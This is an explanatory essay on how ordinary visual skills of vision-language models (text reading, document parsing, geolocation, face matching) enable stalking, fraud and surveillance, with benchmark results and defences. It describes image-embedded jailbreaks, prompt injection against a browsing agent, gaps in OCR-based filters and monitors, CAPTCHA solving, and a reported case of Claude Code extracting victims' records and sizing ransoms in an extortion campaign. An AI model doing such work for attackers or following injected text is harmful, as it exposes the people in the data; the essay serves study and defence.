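# Misuse of ordinary visual skills in AI models: text reading, document parsing, geolocation and face matching, and how to control them

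## What a neutral visual skill is and how it comes to cause harm

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to hear a menu read aloud, pull the totals out of a scanned invoice, or find out which town a holiday picture shows. Each use relies on a perceptual skill, an ability to extract information from an image. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text in an image into machine-readable text, and document parsing also extracts a document's fields, tables and structure. Geolocation uses what a photo shows, not location data stored in the file, to infer where it was taken. Face matching covers face verification, which decides whether two images show the same person, and face identification, which finds whose face it is among many known people.

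These skills have mostly ordinary uses, but each can also help someone stalk, defraud, surveil or extort other people. It is difficult to decide how to release a model with these skills because a harmful request often looks exactly like a harmless one.

### From image to answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, describes a design with three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then refines those lists against one another until each carries some local detail and some sense of the whole scene. Engineers call the results visual tokens. A connecting component makes the visual tokens available to a language model, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With v for the visual tokens, q for the user's question and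 t₁ … tₙ for the answer, the model assigns the probability

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q)

and draws each next token from it. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of text-reading systems, gives the same chain, and its examples include a single model, HunyuanOCR-1.5, that transcribes, parses documents, answers questions and translates. The design has no separate compartment for geolocation or for faces. Everything passes through the same tokens.

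Models often acquire these skills during training without anyone intending it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP's one task was to work out which of the N × N possible pairings in a batch of N images and N texts were real. A network that has learned what Lisbon trams look like can more easily match a caption about an evening tram in Lisbon to the right photo, and one that can read signs can more easily match a shopfront to its text. When the team tested CLIP on more than 30 existing datasets, they found that its abilities included OCR and geolocation.

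CLIP also learned to put names to faces. It picked the right celebrity out of 100 names 59.2% of the time, and out of 1,000 names 43.3% of the time. Commercial celebrity recognisers did better, but Radford and colleagues thought the result mattered because CLIP had learned the names from general web data, with no training data made for the purpose. They also expected that models would need fewer and fewer pictures of a person to link a face to a name. Models that write text are trained on a different task, but they also pick up skills as a side effect. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report for an early model of this kind, describes training it first to predict the next word, on text and images from the internet and from licensed sources. Developers train some skills on purpose, especially OCR, but a model may learn to geolocate photos even if its developer never wanted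 it to.

### Dual use in perception

A dual-use skill can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Almost all perception skills are dual-use, and Radford and colleagues preferred the word "omni-use". The same OCR makes scanned documents searchable, powers screen readers and reads number plates. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) lists disaster response, navigation and geography teaching as benefits of geolocation, and stalking and surveillance as risks. Privacy International's report on geolocation, *Nowhere to Hide?*, adds investigative journalism to the benefits and discriminatory policing to the risks.

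Restricting what a model says about faces can also block harmless uses. Before GPT-4V's release, the organisation Be My Eyes tried the model in a tool that describes the world to blind people, and by September 2023 its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like, which sighted people in a public space can see for themselves. OpenAI worked towards letting the tool describe faces without naming anyone, and trained the model to refuse requests to identify people. The refusals protected strangers from being identified, but they also denied blind users information that sighted people have.

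Anyone who has instructions for making a nerve agent can do harm with them, so a developer can judge a request for them from its words, without knowing who sent it. Refusing also denies the instructions to a few legitimate specialists, but that loss is fairly easy to accept. A street name, by contrast, is already on maps and on the sign at the corner, and learning it doesn't make anyone dangerous. Any harm depends on who asks, whom they are asking about, and what they do next.

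In some requests, the image and the text are each benign but harmful together. OpenAI gave GPT-4V extra training on such prompts. A filter that reads both at once may catch them. It is much less likely to catch a request that appears benign even then, or a harmful task that someone has split into innocent steps.

### One house, three people

A user might give an AI model a photo of a brick terraced house, with a green door, a recycling bin and the edge of a street sign in view, and ask, "Which street is this?"

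A person who asks where a photo of a house was taken may be the owner, who wants to know whether the photo gives away her address before she posts it. It may be a journalist checking the location given in a social media post that claims police raided the house that morning. Or it may be a man who found the photo on the page of his former partner, who moved away without telling him where.

The image file and the wording of the request can be identical in all three cases, and so is the correct answer. The example is realistic. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4V could mostly locate photos only to the level of a city. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked newer models a plain question about location, and GPT-5 came within one kilometre on 28.7% of the photos.

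The model cannot treat these three people differently, because in the formula above the probability of each answer depends only on v and q, which are the same for all three. The wording may vary by chance, but any training that makes the model refuse the stalker makes it refuse the owner at the same rate. Stating a purpose in the question changes little, since the stalker can claim to own the house.

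A developer has to choose one response for everyone who would send the same photo with the same question. Suppose a share s of them mean harm, and an answer does harm H on average when it goes to one of them and good B on average when it goes to anyone else. Refusing is better when s × H is greater than (1 − s) × B. When the harm is rare but very grave, either side can be larger, and the developer can't tell s or H from the photo. H is also smaller than it first looks if a stalker could have found the street with existing tools. Release decisions therefore depend on added risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what those tools already allow.

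### Contextual integrity

Most people would say that the owner and the journalist should be allowed to have the street name but the stalker should not. A theory of privacy that sorts information into public and private has trouble explaining this, because the street name is the same in each case. Helen Nissenbaum (2019) sets out a theory that explains it better in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*.

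Contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy or keeping flows to a minimum. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, school or friendship, each of which has its own roles and purposes. A complete norm specifies five things: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Such conditions include consent, confidence, reciprocity, sale and a judge's warrant. For example, a patient can appropriately tell a doctor about her own symptoms in confidence, but changing only the recipient, from doctor to employer, makes the flow a violation.

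Nissenbaum insists that a description include all five values, because omitting any one makes it ambiguous. She cites two large survey studies in which people interpreted such incomplete descriptions in different ways.

Under the theory, a flow that breaks an existing norm is suspect but not automatically wrong, since a new practice may be better than the old one. An evaluator starts by favouring the settled norm, then compares the two on three grounds: who gains or loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the flow serves the purposes of its setting.

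With the house photo, the subject is the person who lives there, even if nobody is in the picture. Yang and colleagues treat whoever shared the photo as the sender and the person questioning the model as the recipient. The type of information also changes, since the former partner posted a picture of a door and the model outputs her address. Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain in which higher-order data feed on lower-order data, and she asks whether norms for the lower kind are enough for the higher. Here they plainly are not, because letting friends see the door doesn't mean that a man she has fled may have the address.

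Using a model to locate a house from a photo can violate privacy even though anyone can walk past the house. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that under contextual integrity, being in a public place does not mean that "anything goes". Nissenbaum gives the example of a video camera in a public square. The people it films cannot see who is watching them, so reciprocity is lost even if, as the camera's defenders argue, passers-by could see the same people anyway. The house photo is a stronger case because the resident can see a passer-by but not the stalker, and the model gives the stalker the location, which a passer-by already knows.

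The journalist's case is harder to judge. The residents may not want a reporter to know where they live, so her question may well break a norm. But that has to be weighed against readers' interest in a true report, the value of a free press, and the purpose of journalism, which includes checking a claim before printing it. I expect most evaluators would accept the flow on the condition that she keeps the street name out of the article, which is itself a transmission principle.

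The five parameters are weakest at handling what happens after information is shared. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add how the information is used as a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Stalking is a good reason to add it.

### What reaches the model

This convincingly explains why the stalker's question is wrong, but it is hard to use as an instruction to a model, because the model receives almost none of the five values.

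| | Owner | Journalist | Stalker | What the request contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | herself | residents of a house in the news | a former partner | a house, no person |
| Sender | herself | whoever posted the claim | the former partner | nothing |
| Recipient | herself | a reporter | a man she avoids | an unknown user |
| Type of information | her own address | the place of a reported event | where she lives now | a question about a street |
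| Transmission principle | her own to use | for checking a public claim | for friends to look at | nothing |

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) critique research that applies the theory to language models. They argue that an analysis is inconclusive if it leaves even one parameter unstated. They reviewed nine such works and found that most replaced the theory's norms with something easier to compute, such as a list of sensitive data types or the text of a statute. The law is a poor substitute for these norms because photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

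The best answer to the objection is that viewers can infer something about what the person who shared a picture wanted from details such as a protest, a child's face or a famous landmark. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,200 real photos on which trained annotators had marked the proper level of location detail: none (or only very coarse), country or city, or the exact place. Two annotators who labelled the same 200 photos agreed well (Krippendorff's α, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.83), so people with shared guidelines can often judge the proper level from the image. Models did worse. Given the guidelines, the leading ones answered yes-or-no questions about the sharer's intent correctly about 80% of the time. When asked an open-ended question about the location, the best of 14 models matched the human level of detail in only 49.7% of cases.

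The models erred in both directions. GPT-5 gave more detail than the annotators thought proper on 47.6% of photos and less on 7.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, the figures were 11.5% and 39.2%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may interpret the hints better. But even a perfect score would not solve the house problem, because the annotators judged photos without knowing who was asking. Each photo therefore has the same right answer whether the owner, a journalist or a stalker asks. The test also includes few pictures like this one, since outdoor private spaces make up only 2.3% of it, or around 28 photos.

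The setting can often supply the missing values. Nissenbaum allows that a system built for one hospital can take some parameters as fixed, because its users and data are known in advance. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the privacy of what users type into a model in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. Because no single privacy rule suits all the settings a general-purpose model serves, they recommend separate deployments for separate applications. A newsroom that gives a geolocation tool only to its verification desk knows the recipient and purpose before anyone uploads a photo, whereas the operator of a public chatbot does not.

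### Where control can act

Controls can target a model's behaviour, its abilities or the conditions of its use. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, but the model keeps the underlying skill. In capability removal, the developer makes the model unable to do the task by filtering its training data or altering the trained model. Deployment controls are restrictions outside the model, such as access rules, filters, monitoring, product design or law. Whoever runs the service or builds the product decides on these controls, within limits that legislators set. If the developer releases open weights, meaning the model's parameters for anyone to run and modify, many of these deployment decisions pass to the people who download the weights.

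## Testing text reading: CAPTCHAs, number plates and text inside images

Researchers built most tests of text reading for people who digitise documents. A thief or a stalker needs different things from OCR than an archivist does, so developers can't use the usual scores to judge misuse without some reinterpretation.

### What the scores measure

*OCR in the Foundation Model Era* defines OCR as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain all the text visible in the chosen part of the image and nothing the image doesn't show. The strictest score is exact match, the share of items on which the model's text is identical to the correct text after the tester has removed trivial differences. *Q-Mask* (2026) introduces a test with 5,450 questions about text in street scenes and documents, and scores answers by exact match when the model has to read a marked region.

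When the model has to find a given piece of text, the same test uses an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of the true boxes it found). A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

Many document tests are more forgiving and count edits, the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the model's text into the correct text. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, give the usual formula. With p for the model's text, g for the correct text, d(p, g) for the number of edits and |·| for length in characters, the similarity is

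1 − d(p, g) / max(|p|, |g|)

Exact match is the best score for number plates and passwords. If a model gets one character wrong in a seven-character plate, its answer still has a similarity score of 0.86, but the plate it gives belongs to a different car. A model that reads each character correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole plate right only 81% of the time (0.97⁷).

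In October 2026, eight leading document readers scored between 95.6 and 97.4 out of 100 for text similarity on OmniDocBench, a test of full-page transcription. Text in photographs of ordinary scenes is harder to read. On Total-Text, where a system must find and read the words, the best F1 in the survey is 84.6, only a point above the best from 2022.

Some of the best text-reading models are small and have open weights. Alibaba's OvisOCR3, which has 0.8 billion parameters, correctly answered 88.8% of the 1,000 questions in OCRBench, including 284 of the 300 that only require transcribing text. On a harder successor to OCRBench, its English scores were 76.9 for recognising text and 69.9 for finding and reading each word. Xia and colleagues compared models on photographed pages in 17 languages. OvisOCR3, which is free and runs on modest hardware, scored 87.4, ahead of three expensive models: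 Google's Gemini 3 Pro (85.1), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69.3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (63.0). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

General models also read some kinds of text better than others. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) describes a family of text readers with between 1.5 and 34.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and compares them with much larger models on 15 kinds of text. On handwritten Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 19.2% right. PP-OCRv6's developers chose the test, so it may favour their own models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them and GPT-5.5.

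For release decisions, these results mean that plain transcription adds limited risk, because anyone can already download a good tool for turning pictures into text. A new general model adds more risk when it can also reason about what it reads or act on it.

A high score can also hide guessing. A model that generates text relies partly on which words usually follow one another, and when the image is unclear it may invent text or leave some out. The survey mentions one team whose model invented text on blank pages because a bug had kept blank pages out of its training. Its benchmark scores didn't change after the team fixed the bug and retrained it. Guessing from language helps a model read a smudged sentence but not a random string. The document reader MonkeyOCRv2 scored 55.4% on scrambled text, and 72.1% after its developers changed how they trained its visual encoder. Tests of whether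 a model can read passwords should therefore include random strings.

### Passing CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep automated programs out, such as picking every square that contains a traffic light. Someone who can pass CAPTCHAs automatically can open fake accounts in bulk, post spam, or try stolen passwords on a large scale. Early CAPTCHAs tested OCR directly by showing distorted words. Many current ones test recognition, pointing or counting instead.

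OpenAI tested GPT-4V's ability to solve CAPTCHAs before releasing the model in 2023, because a general CAPTCHA breaker that anyone could use would get past defences against bots and let AI systems operate services meant for people. The company ran the model on two public puzzle sets and recorded how often it picked the right answer out of five. It also sampled early users' prompts to see how common requests such as "solve this puzzle" were. The system card reports no CAPTCHA score. A score in that format would be hard to interpret anyway, since guessing alone gets 20% and a real website doesn't offer five possible answers.

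Later tests are closer to real use. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents (models that operate a web browser) on 20 types of modern puzzle. It left out distorted text because simple recognition programs can already solve it. People succeeded 93.3% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the best agent, but all the agents did far worse than people, and the most expensive one solved only 5% of the puzzles.

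*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles from the same collection without the browser, so the model receives only the picture and the instruction. The cleaned set has 378 puzzles of 18 types. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, solved 59.4% on the first try with the website's own wording and 60.7% with clearer instructions. The averages across models were 42.3% and 43.4%, respectively.

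Those averages conceal a sharp split. Models did well when they only had to recognise something, for instance which picture shows a certain animal, and for 11 of the 18 types the average across models was above 40%. Six types stayed below 20%:

- adding up the numbers on dice
- placing a dot at the end of a path
- clicking icons in a given order
- picking the largest area
- selecting the patches that contain an object
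- matching a rotation

When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5 two solved examples of each type of CAPTCHA, its success rate rose from 0% to 50% on rotation CAPTCHAs and from 10% to 25% on click-order CAPTCHAs. It solved none of the other four types.

GPT-5 often identified what to do but failed to do it precisely. In one path puzzle, it described a sensible way to trace the route but clicked more than 700 pixels from the end. In a dice puzzle, it answered 92 when the total was 69. Its arithmetic was consistent, so it probably misread the dice.

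### Why a moderate success rate is enough

Websites usually allow more than one try. If a model solves a puzzle type with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 60% chance of success, three tries all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. The other rows below use the same formula.

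| Success per try | At least one success in three tries | Average tries until the first success, with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 10 |
| 20% | 49% | 5 |
| 40% | 78% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 99% | 1.25 |

Even the success rates in the rows near the top may be good enough for a spammer, who doesn't care which attempts succeed. At a 10% success rate, 1,000 attempts produce about 100 accounts unless the website limits how often a visitor may try.

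The 94% figure applies to a puzzle type that the model solves 60% of the time, not to GPT-5's overall average. That average mixes types the model solves more than 80% of the time with types it almost never solves, so Wang and colleagues apply the formula to each type separately. If a website used only dice puzzles, for example, the model would still almost always fail after three tries. However, attackers can look for websites with easy puzzles, and developers should expect them to.

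The added risk also depends on the cost of a solution. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 solves the easy types in tens of seconds, for less than 10 cents per success. Businesses that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents each and get 80 to 90% right the first time. Spammers could already buy solutions from these businesses, possibly for less, so a model like GPT-5 adds less risk than its success rate suggests. Cheaper models would change this comparison, as would an agent that solves the puzzle in the middle of a longer task.

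Websites can also change the puzzles. When Wang and colleagues redesigned an animal-selection puzzle to require counting and precise location, the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%. I don't expect that result to last long, because all the models date from 2025. Harder puzzles also burden human visitors, especially those who see poorly or can't point precisely.

### Text the photographer overlooked

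People can share text in photos without meaning to. A photo of a new car usually includes the number plate, a selfie at work may include a badge, and a picture of a desk may include an open screen or a password on a sticky note.

Models have become better suited to finding such text. Earlier visual encoders worked on images of 224 to 384 pixels, where small characters could disappear. Newer ones process a picture at its own resolution or cut it into tiles. They also cope better with awkward angles, which matters because text the photographer hasn't noticed often doesn't face the camera. In a test using the same pages under five conditions, an older toolkit fell from 84.7 on flat scans to 38.0 on skewed photos, while every generative system in the survey's comparison stayed above 85. OvisOCR3 scored 93.6 on pages photographed from a screen, almost the same as on scans. The page is still the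 subject of these photos, so the scores probably overstate how well a model would read a note in the background.

Benchmarks cover parts of this problem. The 15 categories in *PP-OCRv6* include screens and the surfaces of physical cards, but not number plates or badges. A developer could fill the gap with staged photos that contain invented plates, names and passwords. The test would include an ordinary request, such as "describe this room", to see whether the model reveals private text nobody asked for, and a direct question about the text to see whether the model can read it. A plate number identifies only a car. Finding the driver requires linking the number to another record, which is a separate skill from reading.

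The best-documented thefts of overlooked text involved no vision-language model. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky described SparkCat, phone malware that searched photo libraries for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Some people keep a screenshot of their recovery phrase, a series of words that restores access to a wallet and lets anyone who has it take the money.

According to *Take my money*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, the malware was hidden in apps that otherwise looked normal. One, a food delivery app, asked for access to photos when the user opened a support chat, where people often send pictures. Once it had permission, the malware ran OCR on the photos, searched the extracted text for terms in several languages, and sent the matching pictures to the attackers. It had been active since at least March 2024. Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan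 stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* counts 10 infected apps in Google's store and 11 in Apple's, where nobody had found a data stealer of this kind before.

People had downloaded the infected apps from Google Play more than 242,000 times, but this figure doesn't measure thefts. Kaspersky sells protection against such malware, but both stores removed the apps, which supports its finding that they were malicious.

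SparkCat did not need especially accurate OCR, because the attackers received the picture itself and the software only had to flag photos worth stealing. Securelist adds that the malware had several ways to filter the text, which made up for reading errors, and that it could have collected passwords and messages from screenshots just as easily.

Similar malware kept appearing. ThaiCERT's *New Spyware “SparkKitty” Found on App Store and Play Store* (2025) describes a strain that tried to steal every image on a phone and also used OCR to look for recovery phrases. Kaspersky (2026) then found a new SparkCat variant in two apps in Apple's store and one in Google's, a year after the stores had removed the original. The Android version searched for Japanese, Korean and Chinese keywords. The iPhone version looked for recovery phrases in English, so it could reach victims in more countries.

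The original SparkCat used an off-the-shelf OCR library for app developers, so neither refusal training in a new vision-language model nor removing that model's ability to read would have stopped it. The controls that mattered were app-store review, which failed more than once, and permission to view photos. A stronger model could add to the danger if it picked out valuable pictures without a list of search terms. To estimate that added risk, a developer would have to compare the model with ordinary OCR software on the same set of staged photos.

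### Text that acts as an instruction

Developers often screen what users type with a moderation classifier, a program that scores text for prohibited content. A classifier that checks only typed text misses words inside an image, which reach the model through the visual tokens.

A user may jailbreak a model by exploiting this gap to get an answer that the developer prohibits, which is one form of jailbreak. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the model will look at for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The user may have done nothing wrong and may be the victim.

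OpenAI dealt with jailbreaks in GPT-4V by running an OCR tool on uploaded images and calculating moderation scores for the extracted text, in addition to checking the typed prompt. OpenAI combined this filter with the model's refusal training and tested the whole system on screenshots of a text dataset that it should refuse. The system refused 100% of them, which met the company's internal target.

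This is good evidence that the method works on screenshots of typed text, which are about the easiest thing for OCR to read. It doesn't show how much of the result came from the filter and how much from the model's training. The system card also doesn't report how often the system refused harmless screenshots, which matters because a system that refused every screenshot would also score 100%.

OCR does not help when a picture replaces a word, because there is no text to extract. OpenAI built training examples of this kind by replacing phrases in harmful requests with images that had the same meaning. After the extra training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests.

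The filter relies on text reading, the same skill that creates the problem, so the instruction gets through if the OCR tool misses text that the model can read. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps an old OCR tool may therefore weaken the safeguard. Making the model worse at reading text would narrow the gap only if the filter kept its own, stronger OCR, because a filter that used the weakened model would miss the same text. A sensible check is to run the OCR tool and the model on the same images, including handwriting, photographed pages and every language the product supports, and count the items that only the model can read.

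Prompt injection matters more once a model can act. OpenAI (2025) describes the safeguards for o3 Operator, an agent that controls a browser using screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. The primary defence, according to OpenAI, is a separate monitor that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects something suspicious. The agent also asks the user to confirm important actions, refuses some high-risk tasks, and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email.

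Without the monitor, the model was susceptible to 20% of the injections in OpenAI's test, compared with 23% for its predecessor. If five such attacks each had an independent 20% chance of working, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. The monitor lowered the risk to users of the actual product by an unknown amount, because OpenAI did not report a rate for the model and monitor together. The agent also asked for confirmation before 94% of the actions where it should have, including every financial transaction in the test, which provided some further protection.

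Like the 2023 filter, the monitor depends on reading the text. Its task is also harder, because a moderation classifier detects prohibited content, whereas an injected instruction may look entirely ordinary. "Send the file to this address" is harmless when it comes from the user but not when it comes from a web page, so the monitor has to determine whose instruction it is.

### How these tests mislead

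Old puzzle sets can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A high score on distorted words means little in 2026, since simple programs could already solve them. A model may also score well on a public set because its training data included the pictures and answers. Old results can also make a new model look safer than it is. The six puzzle types that defeated models in 2025 may not defeat a model released this year, so developers need to test it on them before drawing any reassurance from those results.

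A program that solves a CAPTCHA may still be blocked from the website, because real verification services may also examine a visitor's behaviour, such as how the cursor moves or how many requests come from one address. Wang and colleagues compared each answer with a stored solution and did not contact any verification service. An offline score like this therefore overstates what the model can do on its own. Browser tests such as *Open CaptchaWorld* are closer to real use, but they measure several skills at once. An agent may recognise every traffic light and still fail because it clicks in the wrong place, a fault the next version may fix.

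Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. Suppose a model receives 100 CAPTCHAs, declines 70, and solves 24 of the other 30. A test that counts only correct answers reports 24%, but the model solved 80% of the puzzles it attempted. Even the 80% may be misleading if the model declined the easier puzzles. Scoring rules can also hide refusals. Wang and colleagues, for example, discarded answers that contained text outside the required format, which would include polite refusals. It is better to measure refusal rates and accuracy separately, as OpenAI's 2023 evaluations did. A developer who plans to release open weights should also test a version of the model without refusal training, because people who download the weights may recover any skill the refusals concealed.

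## Testing document parsing: identity papers, records and stolen files

A transcription of a payslip contains names, dates and numbers. Document parsing identifies what each one is, for example that one number is the month's net pay and another is the bank account it goes into. The output is usually a record, a list of field names and values that a spreadsheet or database can sort.

Tables are harder to parse than running text because a cell can't be interpreted without its row and column headings. The model has to recover the grid, including headings that span several columns and rows that continue on the next page. Forms add handwriting and ticked boxes, and the model has to match each answer to its printed label. Some tasks require combining information from several documents. For example, if a medical report and a vehicle licence carry the same name, the address on the licence is probably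 the patient's.

A model can read every character correctly and still put the employer's address in the employee's field. That mistake barely affects transcription scores, so people who test parsing check each field separately.

### Extracting single items

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of private information in images, in English and Chinese. In one of its nine tasks, a model must copy out a particular value, such as the number on an identity card, and only exact matches count. The figures below are for English. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are closed models, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models have open weights, and the smaller one has only four billion parameters.

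| Type of information | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | 78.1% | 68.7% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| Medical records | 50.4% | 55.5% | 40.0% | 49.8% |
| Financial accounts | 44.3% | 52.6% | 67.0% | 76.3% |
| Locations and journeys | 6.8% | 4.3% | 15.4% | 19.7% |

A small model that anyone can download did as well on identity documents as the best closed model. Refusals explain little of this result, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused none of the English identity questions and GPT-5 refused 7.5%. All four models date from 2025, and their successors probably score higher. But OvisOCR3, a small open-weight model for reading text, also beat larger closed models on photographed pages, so the pattern isn't limited to this benchmark.

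These accuracies are too low for anyone who needs fully correct records. If a model gets each field right 78% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a five-field record right only 29% of the time (0.78⁵). An accountant would have to check everything, while a thief looking for a few valuable files can tolerate far more mistakes.

### Linking documents to a person

Most of MultiPriv is about linking. Sun and colleagues argue that a stray detail does little harm until someone connects it to an individual, and they write the risk from an image x as

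R(x) = λ if the model links x to the target person, and ε otherwise,

where ε is much smaller than λ. To test linking without exposing anyone, they invented 40 people and made ten images for each, such as identity cards, medical reports and bank cards, along with a written profile. A separate set of 1,119 images covers 36 types of private information.

Four of the nine tasks concern single items: recognising direct identifiers such as names, recognising indirect ones such as a health condition, copying out a value, and marking where it appears. The other five require a link:

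- deciding whether two images concern the same person
- inferring one private fact from another
- following a chain of clues through several documents
- finding the name that belongs to a separate face picture
- matching an image to one of several written profiles

One chained question gives the date and type of a medical examination and asks where the patient lives. The model has to find the patient's name on the report, find the vehicle licence in that name, and read the address on it. It earns credit for each step it completes.

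Sun and colleagues say they evaluated more than 50 models, but that figure seems to count some models twice. Their results list 30 models on the single-item tasks and 18 on the linking tasks, with many in both lists. Eleven of the 18 scored above 80% on linking, averaged over the tasks and the two languages. Size made little difference, as the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 87.1% and the version eight times larger scored 87.4%.

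The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, so a model's score can understate its ability, as in CAPTCHA tests. For some models, the researchers also calculated accuracy on only the questions each model answered.

| Model | Accuracy on all linking questions | Accuracy when it answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
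| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 looks half as capable as Qwen3-VL in the first column and slightly more capable in the second, but the second column may overstate GPT-5's ability if it declined the harder questions.

Refusal rates also varied oddly between tasks. GPT-5 refused 39% of the English questions that asked it to put a name to a face or record, but only 11% of those that asked it to match an image, such as a bank card, to a written profile. It correctly answered all the matching questions it didn't refuse, though there seem to have been only 27 matching questions, so one question moves the score by almost four points. Across all the models, an average of 2.7% of requests to copy out a private value were refused. GPT-5 also refused more of the linking questions in Chinese (56%) than in English (43%).

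When GPT-5's reasoning setting was raised from lowest to highest, its refusal rate rose from 30% to 68% and its score fell from 50% to 10%. Refusals can't explain the whole drop, because the model would still have scored about 29% if it had got 91% of the questions it didn't refuse right. A tester who saw only the 10% score might wrongly attribute the other failures to safety training.

MultiPriv's conclusion that reasoning drives privacy risk more than perception does is uncertain for two reasons. Linking scores are higher than extraction scores, but the tasks use different scoring rules, so the gap doesn't show which skill is more dangerous. Some details are also harmful without being linked to a person. The wallet recovery phrases that SparkCat stole were worth money even to a thief who didn't know whose they were.

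The test also doesn't require the model to search for the relevant files. The chained question above comes with three images, including the two needed to answer it. Someone with a stolen archive would first have to find those two among thousands, many about people with similar names. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is noisier and less complete than their invented profiles. A harder test would hide files about a few dozen invented people in a large archive and count false links as well as true ones, because attaching the wrong address to a name can harm a stranger.

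### What attackers have done with records

The best-documented case is an extortion campaign described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned networks for weaknesses, collected passwords and wrote malware, so much of its work did not involve documents.

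Once the criminal had the files, Claude extracted social security numbers, bank details and patient information, and organised thousands of individual records. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes included exact financial figures and employee numbers, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. For each victim, Claude listed several ways to profit, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data, or threatening the people named in it.

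Anthropic does not say whether Claude received any of these files as images. Stolen databases and spreadsheets are already machine-readable, so the analysis may have involved no visual skill. Anthropic also does not give an error rate, the number of files Claude read, or an estimate of how long the criminal would have needed without Claude. The account is good evidence that criminals want bulk analysis of records, but weak evidence about vision-language models.

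Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a spying operation that Anthropic links to Russia used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, alongside phishing and malware. In another, an operator in China used Claude to turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures. Each dossier followed a template with a field for anything that might give leverage over the person. According to Anthropic, this one operator was doing the work of a team of analysts.

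In two other cases, Claude's main contribution was software. A French-speaking hacktivist used it to build a search engine that joined tens of millions of leaked records, including national health identifiers, and let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Such a program can match records without a model reading any of them. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that could produce a dossier on any phone number. A different model, running on the service's own machines, wrote the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform.

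OpenAI's published cases are less closely related to document parsing. In 2025 the company banned accounts that it suspected of state-linked surveillance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring what "key persons" posted online. ChatGPT's response contained about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

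None of these reports documents an attacker using a vision-language model to parse stolen scans, but some attackers may have done so. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, not typical. It also sees only the use of its own models, and no AI company would have a record of a thief running a small document reader on a home computer. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring.

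### The cost of reading everything

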